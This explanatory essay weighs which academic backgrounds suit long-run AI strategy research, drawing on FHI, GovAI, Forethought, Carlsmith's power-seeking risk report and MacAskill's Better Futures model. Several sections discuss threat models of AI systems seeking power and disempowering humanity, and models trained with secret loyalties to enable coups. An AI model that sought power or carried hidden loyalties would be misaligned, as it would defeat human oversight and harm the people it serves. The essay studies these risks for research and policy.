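# Backgrounds and skills suited to research on long-run AI strategy and governance

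## What long-run AI strategy research is and how its quality could be judged

AI strategy research is the study of how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI. It covers the politics, economics, military uses and ethics of AI systems far more capable than today's, and it looks decades ahead, sometimes much further. Researchers come to it from philosophy, economics, computer science, physics, history and other subjects. It is an open question which background prepares people best, and the answer depends partly on what the research is for and how its quality can be judged.

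### The kinds of work

Macrostrategy is the most general part of strategy research. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes people who look for unnoticed issues, rank known ones, and ask what kind of future to aim for. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines macrostrategy as the study of how present-day actions may affect humanity's distant future. Much of the work involves searching for what Bostrom calls crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that radically change the expected value of a course of action. Sandberg compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down. A typical macrostrategy question is whether it does more good to lower the chance of human extinction or to improve the future that a surviving humanity would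 have.

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and agreements that could steer how AI is built and used. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) organises its research around four questions, which concern responsible conduct by developers, the use of regulation, access to computing power, and the role international coordination can play in reducing risks from AI.

Policy work puts such ideas into practice. People in governments, companies and campaigning groups draft laws, negotiate, lobby and allocate money. One question they face is how the US Department of Labor should meet its mandate, under the federal AI Action Plan, to better measure AI's effects on work. GovAI researchers worked on that question in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

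Technical AI governance is the technical work that governance depends on, such as developing ways to measure models or verify an agreement. One sample question is what protocol could tie each AI agent to a person who is responsible for its actions. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks like making phone calls or buying goods online, and a law that makes users liable for their agents is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whose agent did the damage. GovAI's researchers suggest building on login systems that websites already use.

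A single topic can involve all of these. Forethought, a research non-profit, studies the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power in a coup. Judging whether this is among the main dangers of advanced AI is macrostrategy, and working out which checks on military AI would prevent it is governance research. Finding a secret loyalty that somebody has trained into a model requires technical methods. Somebody also has to write the legislation. Forethought's *Careers* page describes one staff member who works with AI companies on audits for secret loyalties and with think tanks on draft laws. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to what a researcher does, and 80,000 Hours says that even macrostrategy has no single agreed name.

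### Institutions and size

Much of the field grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, credits it with the concept of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential, though Bostrom had already published on the subject in 2002. Sandberg, a long-time member, recalls that FHI early on had three salaried researchers besides the director and focused on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The result was *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the institute far more money. Just before the pandemic FHI had around 40 staff. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020,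 and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames university bureaucracy but also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. He was an insider, but Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* also traced the closure to the Faculty's decisions.

GovAI began inside FHI. Allan Dafoe joined the institute in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. The programme became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021. GovAI gives 2018 as its founding date and counts a group at Yale from 2016 among its forerunners. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship that year.

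The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, and published mainly in academic journals. Their papers on AI range from the decision theory of systems that let people switch them off to economic growth under transformative AI. Forethought, which opened as an AI strategy group in 2025, compares its style to FHI's, and 80,000 Hours calls it the clearest current example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy.

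80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI. In October 2025, a Forethought researcher guessed that about 50 people gave significant attention to the questions Forethought studies. Forethought then had nine staff, six of them researchers. The researcher added that the guess could easily miss people, because the field has no shared vocabulary that would help find them. Neither figure covers AI governance research, which has spread to think tanks and institutes in many countries.

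### Why the choice of background is hard

Unlike bridge design, long-run AI strategy research has no set list of required training, partly because its concepts are unsettled. One person may use "intelligence explosion" to mean a sudden jump inside one laboratory, while another means several years of acceleration across a whole industry. Evidence against the sudden jump would not rule out the slower version. Researchers have to separate such meanings before they can apply a method. Carrick Flynn, then at FHI, named this task disentanglement research in 2017.

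The questions also cross disciplines. To judge the danger of an AI-enabled coup, one needs to know whether an engineer could build a hidden loyalty into a model, how often past coups failed because soldiers refused orders, and who in a company or ministry has the authority to change whose instructions an AI system follows. A computer scientist, a historian and a lawyer each know part of the answer, but none of them can estimate the danger without the other two, and someone has to notice where their assumptions conflict.

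Another difficulty is that the systems being studied do not yet exist. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, recalls that the most impressive AI systems of ten years ago were "more or less toys" that played Go and Atari games. Governance researchers can now study real products, users and accidents. Macrostrategy has gained less, because nobody can collect data on a superintelligent system or on a society in which digital minds have rights. Expert knowledge of present systems is some help, but it is uncertain how much of it will carry over. A specialist in the game-playing programs of 2016, for example, would have had to relearn a good deal by now.

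Finally, researchers can rarely check their conclusions, which 80,000 Hours lists among the drawbacks of the career. Even a prediction with dates may be hard to judge. Bostrom argued in a 1997 paper that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Those years have passed, but whether he was right depends on how much computation the human brain performs, and Sandberg notes that such forecasts are sensitive to that assumption. Warnings that people act on are also hard to check. If fear of coups leads companies to audit their models and no coup follows, nobody learns whether the audits prevented one or there was never any danger.

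The exceptions are mostly on narrower questions. GovAI recruited subject-matter experts and forecasters to estimate how language models would affect the risk of epidemics, and found that models had already crossed capability thresholds that the experts did not expect until after 2030. The error was discovered quickly because the experts had specified a date and a measurable threshold. A macrostrategy paper on how to divide the resources of space can't be checked in this way, so readers, who have themselves been trained in particular disciplines, have to judge it by its arguments.

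### Three tests of useful research

A piece of strategy research can be useful by giving other people questions they can answer, by changing a decision, or by turning out to be correct.

FHI openly aimed to produce answerable questions. Sandberg describes its job as finding overlooked topics, showing that progress on them was possible, and then handing them to others. This worked with surveys of AI researchers. FHI pioneered systematically asking experts when they expected future developments in AI, follow-up surveys appeared in 2022 and 2023, and the practice is now common. Of the three, this achievement is probably the easiest to check, because an observer can look for the later work. But later work also follows money and prestige, so a famous institute can set dozens of people to work on an unimportant question.

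Whether research changes decisions is a measure closer to what funders want. The Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder, expected its institutes to answer the "so what?" question of how their research could change the world. Forethought reports on its *Donate* page that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, in which extreme power concentration is second. It also claims that its work led to the creation of a venture-capital fund for AI safety. Forethought has an interest in making these claims on a fundraising page, although 80,000 Hours could easily contradict the one about its ranking if it were false. Influence also depends on contacts and clear writing as well as the quality of the thinking, and research may change a decision for the worse.

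Correctness matters most in the end but is the hardest quality to establish. Sandberg claims a partial vindication for FHI, which took transformative AI seriously when most mainstream thinkers did not expect fast progress. The claim is fair, but it applies only to a broad expectation, and we don't yet know how many of the institute's more specific claims about AI will hold up. A researcher can also reach a true conclusion through a bad argument, which gives little reason to trust their next conclusion.

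A paper can have one of these achievements without the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a 2016 paper predicted that one company would soon lead all the others by several years, and advised governments to plan for a single developer. Suppose it also distinguished the possible causes of such a lead: secrecy, access to chips, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Ten years later, several companies are roughly level, so the prediction was wrong. But the paper still helped the field, because economists and engineers have since measured each cause and credit the paper with showing them what to measure. If a ministry had followed the paper's advice, the paper would also have changed a decision, but it would have made the ministry's plans worse.

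Forethought says early writing on AI risk by Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano played a crucial part in starting today's efforts, but concedes that they did not get everything, "or even most things", right. In a programme linked to FHI, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne devised a new way to analyse which jobs machines might take over, which produced the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Two later Oxford programmes continued the research, so it clearly led to further work, but whether the figure is correct is harder to settle. Sandberg calls it widely cited and misunderstood. A share of jobs "at risk" is not by itself a forecast of how many will have disappeared by a given year, so employment statistics alone cannot confirm or refute it.

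The three achievements plausibly require different abilities. Framing a question that others can answer takes skill with concepts, while changing a decision takes some knowledge of the people who make it. Correct predictions may depend more on knowing the subject and practising forecasting. If so, there may be no single best background, and anyone who argues for philosophers or for engineers should state which kind of usefulness they mean.

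The most direct evidence would come from a study that had judges rate strategy papers without knowing who wrote them, then compared the ratings with the authors' training. Such a study would be difficult because the judges would have to agree on what they were rating, and if a field of some 50 people is split among six or more disciplines, each group contains only a handful of authors. A gap between philosophers and physicists could also be a selection effect, reflecting who enters each subject rather than what they learned there.

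Indirect evidence is easier to find. One can infer from the research questions which skills they seem to need, but this does not establish that people with those skills do better work. Job advertisements and hiring decisions show which skills and backgrounds employers believe are useful. The careers of influential authors show who succeeded, but leave out people with the same training who tried and failed. Education research can measure how academic training affects people's reasoning on test problems, but it is uncertain whether skills learned in one subject transfer to other kinds of problems. Forecasting tournaments come closest to measuring correctness because they score people's predictions against actual outcomes, but they can score only questions that events have already settled.

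## The case for conceptual analysis and the objections to it

Conceptual analysis makes a vague question answerable by separating the meanings of its terms, the assumptions behind it and the cases it might cover. Philosophers spend more of their training on this than most people do, so if AI strategy depends on it, that is some reason to recruit them. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) argued that it does. He had been FHI's main recruiter for more than a year and was writing for the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

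### Flynn's argument

A strategy for advanced AI has to deal with arms races, how openly researchers should publish, and whether one developer or several will hold the most powerful systems. In 2017, Flynn found that these questions were poorly defined and that the answer to each depended on the others, so an economist or a lawyer who wanted to help had nothing definite to work on.

Flynn thought policy had to wait for the specialists' results. He thought nobody could yet say whether governments should loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, build a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He distrusted the usual rules of thumb, having heard plausible, if tentative, arguments that openness and antitrust law might do harm and that weaker cyber security might do good. He also expected mistakes to last, because it is hard to pass the opposite of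 a law one has recently lobbied for, and easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He advised people to hold back until the overall picture was clear, except on a few safe recommendations such as funding safety research.

If this argument is right, the scarce people are those who can clarify questions, and one good clarification can give work to dozens or hundreds of others. But even if the questions are unclear, it is doubtful that clarifying them is the only bottleneck. Some readers of Flynn's draft questioned how central this kind of research was, and he attributed the disagreement to differing views about how many well-defined questions remained unanswered. If there were many, specialists could have started on them at once. Flynn still listed Chinese politics, international relations, law, quantitative social science and government experience among the expertise in demand.

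He described the skill as a separate aptitude that "does not necessarily correlate strongly with other talents or expertise". He based this on having tried the work and failed, and on having watched people he considered much more capable struggle with it. He thought good work of this type was easy to recognise once finished, but that only a record of success showed in advance who could do it. When a commenter asked which existing disciplines came closest, he named very good analytic philosophy, the tradition that works by exact definition and explicit argument, and gave Bostrom as the example. He also named mathematicians, theoretical physicists and model builders, as well as the economist Ronald Coase and Thomas Schelling, who wrote on nuclear strategy.

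These claims do not fit together well as hiring advice. If the aptitude correlates weakly with other expertise, a philosophy degree should be a weak sign of it too. Any advantage philosophers show may also be a selection effect. The people Flynn holds up as models come from several departments, so they support a style of thinking more than a subject. Flynn had studied law, economics and international studies, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Carrick Flynn* (2022). His best advice on how to do disentanglement research was to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

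Commenters mostly welcomed the idea and asked what it meant. Lee Sharkey observed that disentanglement research itself needed disentangling. Another commenter proposed a written test of a page or two, designed by someone with Bostrom's abilities. This is a fair challenge to Flynn's view that only a track record reveals the skill, because if good work is easy to recognise, examiners should be able to mark a sample from someone with no record. The term saw modest use. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021), a career guide, adopted it on the grounds that the field's key questions "have not been formalised", but the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* page lists only one post under the heading. Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". The label does not specify which claims he gave up, so it refutes none of them, but they cannot be taken as his present view.

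### Sorting scenarios

As an example for Flynn's post, Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's director, asked what the plausible scenarios of AI development are and how their implications for policy differ. AI might improve steadily and piece by piece, as industrial technology did, or a breakthrough might take it suddenly from roughly its present abilities to better-than-human performance at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought something unlike either extreme was more likely. He noted that Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each written at length about the future of AI but found it difficult to explain to one another exactly how their views differed. He hoped a good classification of scenarios would let people say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

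Suppose a government considers making AI companies report serious accidents. If progress is steady, the early accidents will involve fairly weak systems, and regulators can learn from the reports before stronger systems arrive. If one laboratory makes a sudden jump, the first serious accident may involve a system that nobody can stop, and the reports will come too late. Less obviously, progress could be steady while companies keep their best systems for internal use. Reports would then help only if the law covered internal use. It is easier to notice this third case after separating how fast AI progresses from who gets to see that progress.

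The exercise does not settle which scenario will happen. But an engineer could now estimate how likely a sudden jump is, and a lawyer could draft a definition of internal use. Neither would have known before the sorting that their work was needed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) did the same kind of work on a larger scale. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans based on a model of the world; and whose models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what the systems would gain by having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically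 aware.

Carlsmith then divided the worry into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Thorstad gave the premises short names, such as Possibility and Incentives, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The disciplines in the last column are based on the kind of evidence each premise calls for and are not from Carlsmith.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Training that bears on it |
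|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: developers can build APS systems, and can afford to | 65% | 65% | Machine learning, chip hardware, forecasting |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Economics, software engineering |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Machine learning, conceptual analysis |
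| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Regulation, organisations, international relations |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Security studies, political science, history |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Moral philosophy |

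Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

Most of the conceptual work is in the definitions. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would never seek power in unintended ways in any situation from one that will not do so in the situations it actually meets. He expects the first to be very difficult to build but is much less sure about the second, because developers can also limit a system's abilities and control its surroundings. Someone who confused the two could mistake good evidence that perfect safety is out of reach for evidence that disaster is likely. Carlsmith also explains what he means by an incentive. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every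 buyer would prefer a fireproof one. Similarly, companies could have an incentive to build planning systems that nobody wanted for their own sake.

The probabilities depend on other kinds of knowledge. Carlsmith's 65% for Possibility draws on forecasts of AI progress, and he tells readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. His doubt about Incentives is that collections of specialised programs might do most jobs without any single system that plans, which an engineer could judge better than a philosopher. He weighs how companies and governments would respond to smaller accidents when assessing the power-seeking premise, and he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. He gives Disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity. He says he hasn't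 thought very much about the premise that belongs most plainly to moral philosophy.

Readers can change the probability of any premise and recalculate the total. Raising Alignment difficulty from 40% to 80%, with the other premises unchanged, doubles the total to 10.3%. A reader impressed by the progress of AI since 2021 might set Possibility at 100%, which gives 7.9%. Raising Catastrophe from 95% to 100% increases the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, though a reader who thought a world run by AI was as likely to be good as not would set it at 50% and get 2.7%. At Carlsmith's values, a machine-learning researcher who settled the Alignment difficulty premise would therefore change the total much more than a philosopher who settled the Catastrophe premise.

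The breakdown also shows where people disagree. Garfinkel, who reviewed the report, arrived at 0.4%, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. They agreed on Incentives. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, the ratio between two people's estimates matters more than the difference in percentage points. The largest proportional gap was over Alignment difficulty, where Garfinkel gave 15% and Carlsmith 40%, since Garfinkel found it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that do not seek power. The next largest was over Possibility, which Garfinkel put at 30% and Carlsmith at 65%. Their totals alone would not have shown that they disagreed mainly about how machine learning works and how fast it will advance.

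### Whether multiplying premises biases the result

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was an artefact of his method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he argued that people who want to look reasonable give each uncertain step a probability near one half, so an argument with *n* steps ends near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, whatever its subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two. Soares's own estimate was at least 77%.

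He also thought that most people set the later probabilities much too low. If the first few steps of a story come true, they probably share a cause that will make the remaining steps more likely too. For example, a civilisation that fails to heed warnings about AI at one stage will probably fail again at the next. Carlsmith acknowledged in his report that people may not fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true.

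Soares and Carlsmith each tried the argument in a longer and a shorter form. Soares got 77% with three steps and 69% with quick guesses for all six, so even a critic who knew about the bias got a lower answer with more steps. Carlsmith's three-premise version used 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original result. This counts a little in his favour, because an answer that depended only on the number of steps would have risen when he used fewer. But he was used to his six premises and checked the short version against them, and he did not claim that the exercise proved much.

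Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to go right. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, multiplying the probabilities is correct. He thought the skill was to divide an argument into as many parts as it really has, and to make any hidden common cause a separate premise. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a discussion of the report, he added that leaving a claim undivided can hide how much it assumes. A commenter in the same discussion had the opposite worry, that 5% for catastrophe seemed far too confident. It means being about 95% sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

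Soares suggested that Carlsmith also list the requirements for survival. Humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Cautious guesses of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same caution now leads to an alarming estimate. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three, because a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. That seems right, and the same doubt applies to his own list of premises for catastrophe. As he concedes, a catastrophe could happen even if one of them were false, for instance if somebody released a dangerous system by accident, so his estimate of the probability of catastrophe is a lower bound.

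In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates raised the opposite objection. When someone's uncertainty about each conditional probability covers several orders of magnitude, a few very high values can pull up the average, and Bates concluded that the risk was more likely than not below 3%. The method can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk. To correct these errors, a researcher needs probability theory and enough knowledge of AI and institutions to tell which premises depend on each other.

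### Probabilities as a basis for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such probability estimates should have no role in government decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a trusted theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust their judgement. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones because the physics is well understood. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable events or theory for human extinction through AI, so only the forecaster's judgement remains.

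A good record in other forecasts does not help much, they argue, and they support this with a calculation. In it, one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and a rival does the same but never goes below a floor *ε* of 1%. The rival may therefore exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly, only a fraction *ε* of events fall below the floor. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the better forecaster gains about *ε* on each of those events, so the average advantage over all events is about *ε*². Chance variation in an average of *N* forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so it takes about 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to tell the two apart, which is more than anyone will ever make. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it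 takes about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state must give people reasons for restricting their freedom if the restriction is to be legitimate, and that a number nobody can explain is not a reason. They accept forecasts of extinction as an academic activity and forecasts of nearer milestones for use in policy. They think governments should choose measures that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible.

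Carlsmith would accept much of this. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for each premise, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He gave numbers because "significant risk" means different things to different readers, and because he wanted people to argue about particular premises. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to basing a law on the 5% estimate, but much less to dividing the argument into premises.

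*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenario planning. The argument holds for milestones, where Narayanan and Kapoor already agree, but it does not answer the calculation about rare events. A reader of their essay raised a harder problem, asking how they can be confident, if the risk is so uncertain, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make the danger worse. The reader also thought a sensible policy should hold up whether the risk turns out to be high or low. Finding such policies requires setting out the possible situations and testing each proposal against them. Garfinkel's classification was meant for that task, and it requires no probability of extinction.

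### Outsiders' theories of institutions

Another objection to Flynn is that the people doing the analysis may not know enough about the institutions involved. Jade Leung, whom he quoted on what disentanglement research might produce, had suggested breaking a future scenario into mutually exclusive hypotheses that together cover every possibility. A commenter with experience of the medical establishment predicted that if ten clever effective altruists did this for medicine, they would produce nonsense that someone with years of experience could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities that are just as complicated, so the field may lack people who have held senior positions in them.

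The dispute over Carlsmith's premises gives the objection some support. Soares expected governments to waste any warning from an AI accident, because the coronavirus pandemic, which he estimated had cost ten trillion dollars, had not led them to ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but noted that the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had also provoked reactions worth studying. Both were outsiders choosing among famous cases. Someone who had worked for a nuclear regulator could explain who demanded changes after an accident, which rules followed, and whether AI companies would face similar pressure.

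The objection is strong for premises about power-seeking and disempowerment, where the outcome depends on what officials and managers do. It is much weaker against the distinction between a system that would never seek power and one that will not do so in practice, because drawing that distinction requires no knowledge of ministries. If an expert can refute a bad hypothesis in minutes, the simplest remedy is to show experts the hypotheses before publication. That requires analysts who know whom to ask and will give up a neat scheme when an expert finds it wrong. Practical experience also has limits, because regulators gained theirs in industries whose products did not make plans of their own.

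The commenter advised people interested in AI strategy to spend time working inside such institutions, even on less important problems. Flynn also wanted people to take influential posts in government, but mainly so that they could act quickly once researchers had settled the strategy, whereas the commenter saw time in government as part of the research.

### Waiting for clarity

Several readers doubted that the strategy would ever be settled, and one suggested starting with modest policies and learning from the results. This reader argued that governments can often amend a bad rule, whereas a mistake in the design of a powerful AI system may allow no second attempt. Another reader added that early mistakes do less harm than late ones as long as they are reversible, and that whoever joins a debate first influences how everyone else frames it. Flynn's case for waiting relied on the risk of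 lasting mistakes, so the disagreement is partly about which policies can be undone. A reporting duty, for example, is much easier to undo than a national laboratory with thousands of employees and a rival abroad. The second reader proposed research on which policies are reversible.

Flynn wrote that many areas of policy work were "necessarily on hold" until strategy research advanced. This was partly advice to his own community, but as a forecast about governments it was wrong. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These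 governments acted without waiting for researchers to agree on what an intelligence explosion is. In 2017, a commenter who claimed an inside view of Washington had predicted that if strategists held back, there would still be policy, but it would be less carefully considered.

The existence of these laws does not show whether unclear concepts made them worse. The AI Act presumes that a model could endanger society as a whole if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training and only indirectly what the model can do. Legislators needed a definition before the concept was clear, and they had to combine conceptual work with technical advice and legal drafting during negotiations.

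## What moral philosophy contributes to strategy questions

The moral premise made little difference to Carlsmith's total. In other strategic arguments, changing the moral premise can reverse the conclusion even if everyone agrees on the facts. Training in moral philosophy should help most with those arguments.

### Survival and the quality of the future

Most people who work on long-run AI strategy try to prevent human extinction or a takeover by AI systems. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) of Forethought argues that improving the future humanity gets if it survives deserves roughly equal priority. He expresses the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. Surviving, *S*, is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future almost worthless. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity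 survives, as a fraction of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach.

MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, whose product is 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise *S* to 1 and the product to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise *F* to 1 and the product to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. In general, the ratio of the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)], so flourishing is the larger problem whenever *F* is smaller than *S*. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives ratios from 1.9 (*S* = 65%, *F* = 50%) to 9,801 (*S* = 99%, *F* = 1%).

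These ratios compare the sizes of two problems, but nobody may be able to do much about a large problem. Forethought concedes that if its case fails, this is probably why. Most people want to stay alive and will pay for safety once they understand a danger, but few care how anyone will use distant galaxies. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

The argument mixes moral and empirical premises. The labels in the right-hand column below are not MacAskill's.

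| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| Humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century | Empirical, except for the judgement of which outcomes are almost worthless |
| A single numerical scale can rank all futures, and gambles between them | Moral, with some decision theory |
| Nearly all the value at stake lies after 2100 | Empirical about how long civilisation could last, moral about how much future lives count |
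| If humanity survives, it will achieve 10% of the possible value | Empirical about which societies are likely, moral about what makes them good |
| People today can make a lasting difference to the quality of the future | Empirical |
| Present choices do not affect the risk of extinction in later centuries | Empirical |

The third premise is close to longtermism, the view that the best choices today are those with the best effects on the far future. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), recent defences of longtermism all rely on the astronomical scale of that future, which comes mostly from the number of individuals who might live in it. Someone who thinks that creating extra happy people does not make the world better can reject the conclusion even if they accept every forecast.

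*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends the low figure for *F*. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, with little suffering among animals or digital beings. Such a world could still miss most of the achievable value, for example by staying small if more happy lives would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value behaves like a product of several factors, perhaps happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a low score on one makes the total low even if the others are high. If five factors each take an independent random value between 0 and 1, their expected average is 0.5 but their expected product is only about 0.03. A social scientist could help estimate the scores, but whether to multiply or average them is a moral question.

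Judging the empirical premises of a strategy argument requires knowledge from outside moral philosophy. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists developments that could fix the course of society for a very long time, including AI-enforced institutions and space settlement. MacAskill is not very confident that they will happen. Political scientists and engineers are better placed than moral philosophers to judge how likely they are.

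The model also raises problems of probability. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in the badly run world, by odds of 19 to 1. The future they have saved has an expected value of 1.9%, not the 10% they would have assumed beforehand.

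### A limit on value

The ratio of 36 depends heavily on whether value has an upper limit that a decent society can easily reach. Suppose everyone agrees that humanity, if it survives, will build the common-sense utopia. On a view with a low limit, Moorhouse and MacAskill give this utopia an illustrative value of 0.8. On a view without a limit, where value keeps growing with the resources put to good use, they give it 0.0001, because it occupies a tiny part of the reachable universe. With *S* at 80%, the results are as follows.

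| Moral view | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.79992 | about 40,000 |
| MacAskill's illustrative figure | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| Low limit | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Very low limit | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The facts about AI and society are the same in the rows for "no limit" and "low limit". With a very low limit, preventing catastrophe becomes about five times as important as improving the future.

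Moorhouse and MacAskill argue by elimination that a limit of this kind is implausible. The limit could apply to the value of the whole universe, but the universe may contain countless other civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then cover such a short stretch of the curve that the curve is practically straight there, and value would again grow in proportion to resources. The limit could instead apply to humanity's own contribution, with good and bad things added up separately. If one happy solar system takes humanity more than halfway to the upper limit, then one solar system's worth of misery takes it more than halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that filled every reachable star could therefore lose over half its value through misery around a single star.

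The remaining option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. A million galaxies of misery would then cancel out a million galaxies of happiness, and adding one more happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this too strange to accept.

The elimination is careful, but each step relies on judging an implication absurd, and the view without a limit has absurd implications too. If the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, then a 1% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is a hundred times as good as a guaranteed utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such views can seem fanatical. A reader who finds that gamble harder to accept than the cancelled galaxies may reasonably keep the low limit and reject the ratio of 36. Training in ethics helps people find these implications, but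 it's less clear that it helps them decide which to accept. Psychologists have begun to study that question by experiment.

### Deciding under moral uncertainty

A strategist who cannot tell which moral view is right still has to choose a policy. One method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended in their 2020 book Moral Uncertainty. The strategist gives each moral view a probability, scores every option according to each view, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average score.

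Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views. The first puts no limit on value, and the other two set a low limit but disagree about how bad the worst futures are. Plan A guarantees the common-sense utopia, while plan B offers a 40% chance of the best future and a 60% chance of extinction. If extinction counts as 0 and the best future as 1 on every view, plan A scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, an average of about 0.53. Plan B scores 0.4 on all three, so plan A has the higher average. The same averaging gives an *F* of 0.53 for the common-sense utopia, and with *S* at 80% the ratio between flourishing and survival is 3.5.

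But the scale from 0 to 1 makes the difference in value between extinction and the best future the same on all three views. Suppose instead that the difference between extinction and the common-sense utopia is the same on all three, and set it at 1. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the view without a limit and 1.25 on the others. Plan A scores 1 on every view, while plan B scores 4,000, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of about 1,334. Each view's probability and ranking of the plans are unchanged, but the method now strongly favours plan B.

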